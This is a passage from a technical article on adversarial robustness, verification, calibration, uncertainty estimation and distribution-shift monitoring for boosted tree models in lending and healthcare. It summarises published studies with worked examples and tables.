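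It may be smaller on tables, because incomes and blood pressures do not cluster at two extremes as the pixels in these images do. More than 80 per cent of the pixels are fully black or fully white. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, found that normally trained trees put many thresholds very close to those two values, where a tiny change in shade crosses them.

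### Faster proofs

A lender usually wants to know whether any change up to a certain size could flip a decision. A guaranteed safe distance is enough to answer this, and verification methods provide one. An attack can show only that a model is vulnerable, since a failed attack may have missed a change that would flip the decision.

Verification is simple for a single tree. Each leaf covers a box of possible inputs, so the program measures the distance from the row to every box with a different decision and takes the smallest. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to many trees. It starts by taking the worst leaf within reach in each tree and adding up their values. If that total does not flip the decision, no alteration within reach can flip it.

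Adding up each tree's worst case separately can give a total that is far too pessimistic. Suppose one tree adds 0.5 when the debt ratio is under 0.33 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise, and another tree does the reverse. Their sum is always zero, but adding their worst cases gives 1. Chen and colleagues reduce the error by merging small groups of trees and keeping only combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. Each merger produces another set of boxes, so the program can repeat the step. It can stop at any point with a valid guarantee, and the answer is exact if it merges all the trees.

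Tests of the method used XGBoost models, with every column rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The distances below are averages over test rows, and the times are per row.

| Dataset | Smallest change an attack found | True smallest change | Guaranteed safe distance | Time for exact answer | Time for guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
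| Forest types | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 355 s | 3.39 s |
| Particle collisions | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |
| Spam web pages | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |

(For forest types and particle collisions, the exact figures cover only 50 rows instead of 500.)

Exact verification is practical for the two small medical datasets. On the particle data, checking 10,000 validation rows exactly, one at a time, would take well over a year. The faster method would take less than four hours and still guarantee about 79 per cent of the true distance.

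A reviewer who tests a model only with attacks can greatly overestimate its robustness. On the spam data, the attack's changes were about 35 times as large as necessary to change the model's prediction.

Andriushchenko and Hein found an exact method for computing the worst case when each tree has only one test, and it takes a fraction of a second even with thousands of trees. Each tree uses only one column, so the program can find the worst case for each column separately and add the results. With T trees, the work grows in proportion to T log T, mostly because the program has to sort the thresholds. Lenders that use very shallow trees for interpretability therefore have a second reason to use them.

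Research on verification continues. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026), for example, takes a symbolic approach to measuring how sensitive these models are.

### Verification of neural networks

Exact verification is NP-complete for common neural networks too. The computation an exact solver needs can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units, and in 2019 such solvers could not handle large networks. Faster methods replace each non-linear function with simpler upper and lower bounds. The errors from these bounds can build up from layer to layer, whereas a tree model has only one layer of boxes to combine.

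Andriushchenko and Hein compared their robust trees with networks designed for verification. On handwritten digits, the trees' error under attack was guaranteed to be at most 12.5 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for the best network and 26.9 per cent for the worst. On small colour photographs, the limit was 74.7 per cent for the trees and 68.0 per cent for the best network. Networks are better suited to images than trees are, so the trees did well to come this close. But methods for networks have improved since 2019, so these results do not show which kind of model is easier to verify today. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) examines pretrained networks for tables, which these results do not cover.

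### Choosing splits by their worst case

Verification only measures a model's robustness. One way to improve it is to change how training chooses splits. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* assumes that an adversary can move each row's value by up to ε, so rows within ε of a threshold could fall on either side. The method scores each split by the worst arrangement of these rows. Trying every arrangement would take too long, so the method compares only four: leaving the rows where they are, sending them all left, sending them all right, or swapping those on the left with those on the right.

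For the six loans in the worked example, the best split on debt ratio without an adversary was at 0.35, with a gain of 0.514. If ε is 0.05, applicants C (0.31) and D (0.39) could each cross that threshold.

| Arrangement for the split at 0.35 | Gain |
|---|---|
| C and D stay put | 0.514 |
| Both go right | 0.133 |
| Both go left | 0.050 |
| They swap sides | −0.057 |

The split's worst-case gain is −0.057. With a threshold of 0.52, no applicant is close enough to cross it, so the gain stays at 0.400 and the robust method chooses that threshold. The downside is that D, who defaulted, is now in the same group as the four applicants who repaid.

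Andriushchenko and Hein instead choose each split and its leaf values to minimise an upper limit on the loss under attack, taking all earlier trees into account. They compared the two methods using trees with up to four levels. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary error rate, then the worst-case error rate, which also counts rows that the model would misclassify after some allowed change.

| Dataset (allowed shift) | Ordinary training | Robust splits | Andriushchenko and Hein |
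|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (0.3) | 0.7% / 81.0% | 0.7% / 13.1% | 0.7% / 6.6% |
| Diabetes (0.05) | 22.7% / 55.2% | 22.1% / 40.3% | 27.3% / 35.7% |
| RNA sequences (0.025) | 3.4% / 37.6% | 10.2% / 24.2% | 6.9% / 21.3% |

The worst-case figures are exact, and for Andriushchenko and Hein's models the quick upper limit was almost identical to them. Both methods greatly reduce the worst-case error, but the loss in ordinary accuracy varies. On the diabetes data, which has 154 test patients, Andriushchenko and Hein's method protects the predictions for 30 more patients against small changes but gets seven more wrong on unaltered data. Their models with one test per tree did better still, with the same ordinary error and a worst-case error of 31.8 per cent. The difference is only six patients, but it suggests that deeper trees are not always worth using when robustness matters.

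Robust splits are also easier to use on large tables because they add a small, fixed amount of work for each threshold. Their developers trained a model on 10.5 million simulated particle collisions, although accuracy fell from 76.0 to 70.9 per cent. Computation in Andriushchenko and Hein's method can grow with the square of the number of rows, which for a lender with a million loans could mean tens of thousands of times as many steps as ordinary XGBoost.

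### Retraining on altered rows

A simpler defence is to find altered rows without using gradients and add them to the training data. Kantchelian and colleagues did this in every boosting round, training their model on more than 11 million altered images in all. The model became much harder to fool by changing a few pixels a lot, but easier to fool by changing many pixels a little.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* suggests that this is because boosting leaves earlier trees unchanged, so they keep their weaknesses and only later trees learn from the altered rows found in later rounds. By contrast, each round of adversarial training can change every weight in a neural network.

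Later results are also mixed. Andriushchenko and Hein's version of this defence left a worst-case error of 46.8 per cent on the diabetes data, higher than with either method that builds robustness into the splits. In one test in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a medium-sized attack that had made accuracy collapse left it at 32 per cent after retraining, but a stronger attack still cut it to 7 per cent. Retraining also made a random forest less resistant to medium-sized changes. It is easy to add to an existing system, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

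### Small uniform changes and real tables

All these tests allow every column to shift by the same fraction of its range. That makes some sense for pixels, but much less for a loan application. If incomes in the table run from zero to $1 million, a shift of 0.05 is $50,000. The same shift in age might be three years, a change no applicant can make. Switching email providers is easy, but the change has no obvious size.

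The columns also depend on each other. An applicant who overstates their income by 10 per cent also lowers their debt ratio by about 9 per cent. A test that changes each column independently will include applications that could not exist, so it may find a weakness that nobody could exploit. It may also miss a real weakness if someone can easily change one column by more than the test allows.

Researchers often ignore these limits. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 considered which columns an attacker can change. Only 13 also considered both the valid form of each value and the relationships between columns. Programs that learn to generate realistic rows do not reliably solve the problem. One reviewed study reported that up to 99 per cent of generated rows broke the constraints.

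Verification can handle some of these constraints. Chen and colleagues' method accepts a different range for each column, so a bank can fix an applicant's age and allow a wide range for columns that are easy to change. Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program can include relationships such as "exactly one of these categories applies". A ratio of two changing columns is harder to include because it is not linear.

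Deliberate changes are often the wrong concern in hospitals, because patients rarely have a reason to fool a diagnostic model and do not control their laboratory results. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) criticises the popular breast-cancer dataset as a robustness test for this reason, since its columns describe images taken by doctors. The medical results above are more useful as evidence about measurement error than about deliberate changes. A hospital could set each column's range to the instrument's known error and check whether a patient's risk category could change within that range. This check is cautious because it assumes that all the errors combine in the most harmful way.

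### What changes cost a fraudster

Fraud detection models face real adversaries with limited budgets. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that the cost of a change matters more than its size, because a fraudster doesn't care whether a change is noticeable as long as the payment goes through. They therefore assign a dollar cost to changing each column and add up the costs. They also consider the fraudster's profit, the gain from a successful attack minus its cost, because a $2,000 fraud justifies a more expensive attack than a $200 one.

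The researchers tested logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network on about 600,000 card transactions, assuming that a fraudster could change only three columns. On average across the models, a fraudster with a budget of $10 could flip 45 per cent of the decisions that had been correct, rising to 57 per cent with $30 and 68 per cent with no limit. The researchers estimated the costs of the changes themselves and chose columns that they could treat as independent, so the figures depend on those choices.

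The simplest defence is to remove every column that an adversary can change. This works for any kind of model, and the loss in accuracy depends on how much those columns contribute to the predictions.

| Task | Average accuracy with all columns | Average accuracy without changeable columns |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting automated Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Detecting card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% |
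| Predicting home-loan default | 68.0% | 55.6% |

For Twitter accounts, removing the columns that can be altered barely reduces the model's performance, so a more elaborate defence would be pointless. For home loans, the researchers assumed that applicants could change 28 of the 33 columns, and a model using only the other five did little better than guessing.

A fraudulent payment is still fraud after someone disguises it, but a home loan applicant who pays off a debt may have become a safer borrower, and the model should respond to that change. The lender needs robustness against false or purely cosmetic changes, which often means verifying the applicant's information rather than changing the model.

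Kireev and colleagues also adapted adversarial training to account for costs, but their method needs gradients and so works only on neural networks. Its results depended heavily on modelling the adversary correctly. On the home-loan data, training against an adversary with a fixed budget sometimes increased the profits of one who spent more on larger loans. Training against this second, profit-seeking adversary helped against both.

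### Transferring robustness from a network to trees

The 2023 method uses a neural network to bring cost-aware training to tree models. It first divides numerical columns into bins, so that every column is categorical. It then trains the network against an adversary with a limited budget. The network represents each category as a list of numbers, and training tends to give similar numbers to categories that an adversary can cheaply swap. The method merges categories whose numbers are very close, then trains an ordinary tree model on the merged data. If two email providers are merged, no tree can split between them, so switching from one to the other doesn't change the prediction.

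The table shows the accuracy of LightGBM on three financial datasets, each balanced so that guessing would give 50 per cent. The first figure in each pair is for unaltered data and the second for data under attack. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the share of cases an adversary would have to attack for the robust model to be more accurate overall, if the attacks fell on cases at random.

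| Dataset (adversary's budget) | Ordinary LightGBM | With merged categories | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud ($10) | 81.2% / 53.9% | 79.3% / 78.5% | 7% |
| Fraudulent account applications ($1) | 74.1% / 49.2% | 68.1% / 67.5% | 25% |
| Simulated card transactions ($100) | 83.1% / 69.9% | 79.6% / 72.5% | 57% |

The defence looks worthwhile for the card-fraud data, where it lowers accuracy by two percentage points and blocks nearly all the attacks. For the simulated transactions, it would be worthwhile only if adversaries altered most of the cases. Real fraud is also much rarer than in these balanced datasets, so a bank would need to work out how many extra false alarms or missed frauds each model would produce.

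A method that accounts for the cost of each change can be much more accurate under attack than one that treats all changes alike. On the card-fraud data, a random forest with merged categories was 81.0 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 69.0 per cent for one trained with robust splits. The cost-aware method was also faster to train. Its network took 9.5 minutes and a boosted model with one test per tree took a few seconds more, while an earlier robust method for the same kind of model took almost four hours.

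These accuracy figures come from a search for successful attacks, so they are not guarantees. The random forest's accuracy was identical with and without an attack, which could mean that merging had removed nearly all the information in the changeable columns. A bank considering this method should therefore compare it with deleting those columns.

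## Uncertainty, unfamiliar cases and changing data

Most strange inputs to a hospital's or lender's model are accidents, not attacks. For example, a nurse types a blood pressure of 1,310 instead of 131, a bank starts lending in a new region, or a recession changes who repays. Users need probabilities that match what actually happens, and warnings when a case is unlike the training data or the population changes. Boosted trees can supply good probabilities about as easily as neural networks. Detecting unfamiliar cases and changing populations is harder, and neural networks often fail at it too.

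### Calibrated probabilities

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20 per cent of the patients it gives a 20 per cent risk of readmission should be readmitted. AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks people. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged, but a lender that set interest rates from the halved probabilities would charge too little. FinRegLab points out that credit scores rank borrowers by relative risk, while the likelihood of default changes with the economy. A model's ranking can therefore stay accurate in a recession even when its predicted probabilities become much too low.

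The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. It is calculated by grouping the predictions into bins, finding the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 10 per cent, and 140 of them return. It gives another 500 patients a risk of 40 per cent, and 190 of them (38 per cent) return. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.02, and their weighted average is 0.033.

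*Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) reports the average of this error for predictions of childhood anaemia across several countries: 0.042 for TabPFN, 0.048 for XGBoost, 0.052 for logistic regression and 0.069 for LightGBM. The two tree packages differed more from each other than XGBoost did from TabPFN, so a lender can't assume that boosted trees are well or badly calibrated without checking.

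Developers can correct poor calibration after training using only the model's outputs. Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, divides every score by one number chosen on held-out data. For example, if cases with a score of 2 (a probability of 0.88) turn out positive only 79 per cent of the time, dividing the scores by 1.5 lowers the predicted probability to match. Temperature scaling works on boosted trees without change.

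Some other tree models need an extra step because, according to *V-ECE* (2026), tree ensembles can output probabilities of exactly zero. These correspond to a score of minus infinity, which division cannot correct. The extra step is to mix in a tiny share of even odds. With 999 held-out rows, the paper's formula changes a probability of zero to 0.0005. A boosted model trained with the logistic loss largely avoids the problem because its scores are finite.

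### What neural uncertainty methods lose on trees

A predicted default probability of 0.5 can mean that the training data contained many similar applicants, half of whom defaulted. It can also mean that the data contained no similar applicants, in which case the number is close to arbitrary. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko, 2020) separates data uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcomes, from knowledge uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. Collecting data on more loans of the same kind reduces only knowledge uncertainty.

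Dropout at prediction time is one way to estimate knowledge uncertainty in a neural network. The program repeats the prediction many times, switching off a different random selection of hidden units each time, and measures how much the results vary. Boosted trees have no hidden units. Leaving out random trees is a poor substitute because each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, so the remaining trees don't form a complete model.

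Deep ensembles, which compare the predictions of networks trained from different random starting weights, transfer best to boosted trees. A developer can likewise train several boosted models on different random samples of the rows and compare their predictions.

Methods that measure distances between hidden representations don't apply to trees, which have no hidden representations. A developer can train a separate model to recognise unfamiliar rows instead of measuring distance in the original columns.

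### Measuring disagreement between models

With an ensemble, the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated using entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For a probability p,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero for a certain prediction and highest, at 0.693, for a probability of 0.5. The entropy of the members' average prediction measures total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies measures data uncertainty. Subtracting the second figure from the total leaves knowledge uncertainty.

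| Predictions of two members | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

An average of 0.5 looks the same in the top two rows, but only in the top row do the members disagree.

Malinin and colleagues applied this to boosted trees with ensembles of ten models. In one version, every tree trains on a random subset of the rows, and each model uses a different random seed. In every round, the other version adds noise to the gradients and slightly shrinks the existing model. After enough rounds, this amounts to drawing models at random from the Bayesian posterior, which weights each possible model by how well it fits the data and prior assumptions. The first version has no such guarantee, but the two performed almost equally well.

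Ten models take ten times as much computation as one, so the researchers also built a "virtual ensemble" from a single model of 1,000 trees. They treated its first 550 trees, its first 600 and so on up to all 1,000 as ten separate models. The program already adds up the trees' outputs in order, so it only has to save the running totals. However, all ten models share the first 550 trees, so they tend to make similar predictions.

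The table shows how well each approach separated unfamiliar rows from ordinary test rows when using the noisy version of boosting. The figures are averages calculated from the study's AUCs for each dataset.

| Approach | Eight classification datasets | Ten regression datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One model, total uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Ten models, knowledge uncertainty | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Virtual ensemble, knowledge uncertainty | 0.84 | 0.56 |

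The virtual ensemble works well for classification given how little computation it takes, but for regression it did worse than a single model. Malinin and colleagues suspect the difference comes from categorical columns, which only the classification datasets had and which seem to make the truncated models more varied.

These tests were probably easier than real use. The unfamiliar rows came from unrelated datasets, mostly from one about songs, with categories filled in at random. A patient from a neighbouring hospital would look much more like the training data. The ensembles also did little to help predict which ordinary cases a model would get wrong, because most of those errors came from noise in the outcomes, which a single model's probability already reflects.

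### Absurd values

Boosted models can disagree very little on the inputs where a warning is most needed. Suppose someone enters applicant F's debt ratio as 58 instead of 0.58. Each model in the ensemble returns the same prediction as before, because a tree model's output is flat beyond its outermost thresholds. If two members predicted risks of 0.52 and 0.56 for the correct ratio, they predict the same risks for the mistyped one, and the knowledge uncertainty is only 0.0008.

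Malinin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated dataset with numerical columns, where the models extended their predictions from the edge of the data into the empty region beyond it. Adding more models to the ensemble doesn't solve this.

A lender can catch out-of-range values in single columns by recording each column's lowest and highest values in training and sending any case outside that range to a person. But this check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Ensembles can sometimes catch these. In a simulation, Malinin and colleagues used two columns with nine categories each and left some of the 81 combinations out of training. An ensemble of ten boosted models separated the missing combinations perfectly from the rest.

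### Tests on intensive-care patients

Neural networks can do worse than trees on absurd values, because their outputs may keep changing in the same direction far beyond the range of the training data. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested neural uncertainty methods on networks that predicted in-hospital death from two large collections of intensive-care records. They multiplied one measurement at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. With most methods, including dropout and ordinary deep ensembles, the networks became more confident as the values became more extreme.

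Ulmer and colleagues also left whole groups of patients, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, out of training and then tested whether the uncertainty estimates identified them as unfamiliar. Nearly every method failed for every group except newborns. For emergency patients, the networks' AUC for predicting death fell to between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general, yet their uncertainty estimates were barely better than guessing at identifying these patients as unfamiliar.

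Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, using newer versions of the same collections, eICU and MIMIC-IV. The table gives AUCs for three of their detectors. The first two use a ResNet, and the third is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each row and tries to reconstruct it. Rows it reconstructs badly count as unfamiliar.

| Unfamiliar patients | Low confidence | Distance in hidden representation | Autoencoder |
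|---|---|---|---|
| From MIMIC-IV, after training on eICU | 0.636 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| From eICU, after training on MIMIC-IV | 0.195 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| From other care units (MIMIC-IV) | 0.650 | 0.740 | 0.794 |
| Of other ethnicities (eICU) | 0.513 | 0.584 | 0.551 |
| Aged 70 or under, after training on older patients (eICU) | 0.471 | 0.516 | 0.500 |

A suitable detector can easily recognise patients from another database as unfamiliar. Within one database, patients of a different age or ethnicity are almost impossible to detect, probably because their records overlap heavily with those of familiar patients. An AUC of 0.195, far below guessing, means that the network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar patients than about the familiar ones.

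Neither study tested boosted trees, but the autoencoder result is encouraging for hospitals that use them. An autoencoder uses only the patient's data, so a hospital can run it alongside any prediction model. Probabilistic principal component analysis, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well on patients from another database, so the lack of a hidden representation in boosted trees seems to matter little here. If a hospital knows that its model was built on patients over 70, checking a patient's age works better than any of these detectors.

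### Unfamiliar hospitals with familiar patients

A detector can also raise too many alarms. A patient at a new hospital may have an ordinary illness that the model predicts well, but different equipment and testing practices can cause the detector to flag the record as unusual.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied this with tables in which each row belongs to a group, such as a person or seller. A good detector should accept familiar kinds of case from new groups but flag kinds that were absent from training. On one dataset, TabPFN's typical confidence was 0.98 for familiar gestures by people it had data on, 0.51 for familiar gestures by new people, and 0.76 for an unknown gesture. An alarm based on low confidence would therefore have flagged familiar gestures by new people more readily than the unknown gesture.

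When new groups replaced familiar ones, the AUC of confidence-based detection fell by 0.085 to 0.092 for three pretrained networks, by 0.051 for CatBoost, which uses boosted trees, and by 0.021 for TabM, an ordinary network.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose holding out some groups, scoring their rows using the rest, and treating those scores as the standard for normal cases from a new group. Their detector beat 16 others on 14 tables. It relies on a pretrained network that can accept a different set of training rows without retraining. A hospital chain with boosted trees could use the same idea by training five models, each without a different fifth of its hospitals.

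### Ranges for predicted amounts

A boosted classifier gives a probability, which already expresses data uncertainty. A standard boosted regression model gives only a single number, such as the amount a lender will recover from a bad loan. NGBoost, which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2020, predicts a whole bell curve instead. For each row, the trees produce a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ. Malinin and colleagues used a similar design in their regression tests, with these gradients for a row whose true outcome is y:

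μ − y for the mean, and ½ − ½((y − μ)/σ)² for log σ.

Suppose the model predicts a recovery of $10,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000, and the lender recovers $16,000. The error is three standard deviations, so the gradient for log σ is ½ − 9/2 = −4, and the next tree widens the predicted distribution for similar loans. If the error were one standard deviation, the gradient would be zero and the width would stay the same.

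NGBoost usually assumes a bell curve, which may fit poorly when lenders tend to recover either nearly everything or nearly nothing. It also estimates only data uncertainty, so an implausible input gets the same curve as a row at the edge of the training data.

*Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (Fang, Tan and Hooker, 2025) builds on statistical theory to derive three kinds of interval from a modified form of boosting. A confidence interval covers the average outcome for rows like the one being predicted, a prediction interval covers the individual outcome, and a "reproduction interval" covers the prediction of a model retrained on newly collected data.

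Their method starts from an earlier one called Boulevard, which averages the trees instead of adding them up. Averaging makes the errors follow a bell curve in large samples, but it also shrinks the predictions. Each new tree fits what the current model f̂ leaves of the true pattern f, and the model is λ times the average tree, where λ is now the learning rate. In the long run this gives

f̂ = λ(f − f̂), so f̂ = λf/(1 + λ).

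Even with λ = 1, the model recovers only half of the pattern. Fang and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring a random share of the earlier trees when they fit each new one. If they keep each earlier tree with probability q, the model recovers λf/(1 + λq), which is 91 per cent of the pattern when λ = 1 and q = 0.1. A final rescaling corrects the rest.

The guarantees do not cover an ordinary XGBoost model. They require that each tree's structure not depend on the outcomes used to set its leaf values, which normally means setting aside separate data for the leaves. They also require that the trees eventually stop adapting to earlier ones. Fang and colleagues report that the method works well in experiments even without these changes.

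### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for any model because it uses only the model's outputs. Suppose a lender has 99 past bad loans that it did not use for training. It predicts the amount recovered on each one, measures the errors and sorts them by size. If the 90th smallest error is $3,400, the lender reports each new prediction as a range, plus or minus $3,400. In the long run, at least 90 per cent of these ranges will contain the true amount.

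The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 old loans and the new one is equally likely. The new loan's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n held-out cases and a target of 1 − α, the lender uses the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof holds for any model, including boosted trees and neural networks, but a bad model produces wide ranges.

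The guarantee in conformal prediction is an average over all cases. If a fifth of loans are unusual, ranges that contain the true outcome for 95 per cent of ordinary loans and 70 per cent of unusual ones still reach 90 per cent overall. The problem is worse for rare outcomes. If 5 per cent of borrowers default, a method that always predicts repayment is right 95 per cent of the time but misses every default. A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each group, but each group then needs enough held-out cases of its own.

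Without a correction like this, prediction intervals from boosted trees may be less reliable than those from newer models. *TabReliBench* (2026) ranked methods on 81 regression datasets by how close their 80 per cent intervals came to containing 80 per cent of the true values. Tuned XGBoost had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 4.5 for TabPFN-3.5.

Exchangeability also fails in many of the situations that worry banks and hospitals most. Loans made before a recession are not exchangeable with loans made during one, nor are patients at one hospital with patients at another. The ranges may then contain far fewer than 90 per cent of the true outcomes, and the method does not reveal this until the outcomes are known.

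### How much accuracy falls when the data changes

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) measured the effect of such changes on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. For each task, they trained models on some groups, then tested them on new rows from those groups and on rows from other groups. The table shows the loss of accuracy for tuned XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever did better on held-out rows from the training groups.

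| Task | What differs between training and test groups | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | Race | 4.5 |

Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks on which strong models lost accuracy, so the figures do not show how large a typical loss is. The home-loan test is also extreme, since few lenders would build a model on borrowers at one level of risk and use it on borrowers at another.

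Losses were larger where the share of positive cases changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. This can happen even if the model works exactly as before. For example, a model that catches half of all positive cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of negative ones is right 88 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of cases are positive, but 78 per cent of the time when 30 per cent are.

When only the overall default rate changes, a lender can correct the predicted probabilities without retraining the model. If the rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent, every borrower's odds of default rise by a factor of 2.11, so a predicted risk of 20 per cent becomes 35 per cent. The correction is accurate only if the lender knows the new rate and nothing else has changed.

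No other method in TableShift consistently beat boosted trees, including several neural techniques designed for changing data. Some narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new groups, but mostly by becoming less accurate on the familiar ones. Across all models, higher accuracy on familiar groups tended to go with higher accuracy on new ones. Accuracy on familiar groups is therefore a useful guide for a lender choosing between models, though BeyondArena's grouped tests show that rankings can still change.

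*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines how real tabular data differ between populations. Its benchmark, WhyShift, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs of populations. Most often, the relation between the columns and the outcome changed, so people with the same recorded facts had different outcomes in the two populations. Most research on robust methods assumes that this relation stays the same and the mix of people changes. This may be why methods that train for the worst case among similar populations did no better than ordinary training. The choice of underlying model, such as LightGBM, and its tuning mattered more.

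Pretrained networks also perform worse on changed data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that performance fell for every model it tested, by between 0.003 and 0.060. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) cites earlier work in which boosted trees stayed competitive with networks on data that changes over time, once researchers improved the training procedure.

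### A sepsis warning that lost accuracy

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used, did worse in practice than its developer had reported. Epic gave AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021). The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of sepsis rather than a change in patients.

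In April 2020, staff at the same hospital switched the model off after the pandemic changed the mix of patients and set off false alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model was a logistic regression, and nothing suggests that boosted trees or a neural network would have avoided the problem.

### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, but it can compare new applications with the training data immediately. Many banks use the population stability index, which divides a column or the model's score into bands and adds up

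(a − e) × ln(a/e)

over the bands, where e is a band's share of the training data and a its share now. Suppose that 50, 30 and 20 per cent of past applicants had low, medium and high debt ratios, and that the shares this month are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The index is 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable. Lenders and hospitals should track the share of blank entries too, because a broken data feed often shows up there first.

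The index checks one column at a time, so it can miss new combinations of values. To catch those, a bank can train a boosted model to tell old rows from new ones. If its AUC on held-out rows is close to 0.5, the two sets look alike. A high AUC shows that something has changed, but the change may be harmless.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) try to detect only harmful changes in the data. Their method retrains the last part of a pretrained network to contradict its earlier predictions on the new rows while staying accurate on a set of familiar ones. The network can do both only if the new rows differ enough from the familiar ones, in which case the method raises an alarm. In tests on TabPFN and TabICL across 14 datasets, it matched or beat other methods at detecting harmful changes and raised fewer false alarms. Boosted trees have no last layer to retrain,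 though a bank could train a second boosted model with the same two goals.

None of these checks can detect a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs. For example, if a large employer closes, its workers may apply with the same incomes and debt ratios as before but default more often. The lender can detect this only from outcomes, because the input data look the same. WhyShift suggests that changes of this kind are common.

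Early outcomes such as missed first payments shorten the wait because a lender can count them long before defaults, though some borrowers who miss one payment recover. Even when the final outcomes arrive, a moderate change takes time to confirm. Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans a month and its default rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent. One month's loans would produce about 120 defaults instead of 100, but chance alone often moves that number by 10 or more. Three months' loans would produce about 360 instead of 300, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. If a default means falling behind within a year, the lender will have those figures 15 months after the first loan, when it will have made about 30,000 loans with the same model.

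Hospitals usually learn outcomes faster than lenders do. Hospital staff know within a day whether a patient deteriorated, and within a month whether a discharged patient came back. But staff also treat the patients the model flags. If the treatment works, the patient stays well and the warning looks like a false alarm, so a useful model can appear to be losing accuracy.

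## Explaining individual decisions

A declined applicant may want to know what to correct, and a nurse who sees a high warning score may want to know which reading caused it. Most methods that use a neural network's internals to explain its predictions rely on gradients or hidden representations. Boosted trees have neither in a useful form. Their structure does allow an exact calculation that is impractical for most networks, though deciding what to calculate is harder than calculating it.

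### What there is to inspect

A network's input gradient gives a quick explanation by showing which columns the prediction is most sensitive to. Integrated Gradients, a more careful version, moves from a reference input to the actual one in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. On a boosted model, all of those gradients are zero, so the method would assign zero to every column even if the prediction had changed from approval to refusal.

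Researchers also look inside neural networks using probes, which are small models that predict a fact, such as whether a patient smokes, from a network's hidden representation. If a probe succeeds, the network has computed something related to smoking, even if no input column records it. A boosted model has no hidden representation to probe.

The rules in a gradient-boosted tree model are readable, but there are too many of them. Reading every test behind one applicant's score would still not show whether debt mattered more than income.

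Firms therefore use tools that summarise the rules. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81 per cent of firms using AI had some method of explaining their models. 72 per cent of them used feature importance, which ranks the columns for the model as a whole, and 64 per cent used Shapley values. These figures don't show how many models each firm explains, or how well. Only 34 per cent of firms using or planning to use AI said they completely understood their AI technology. The others lacked a complete understanding mostly because outside suppliers had built some of it.

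### Shapley values on a small tree
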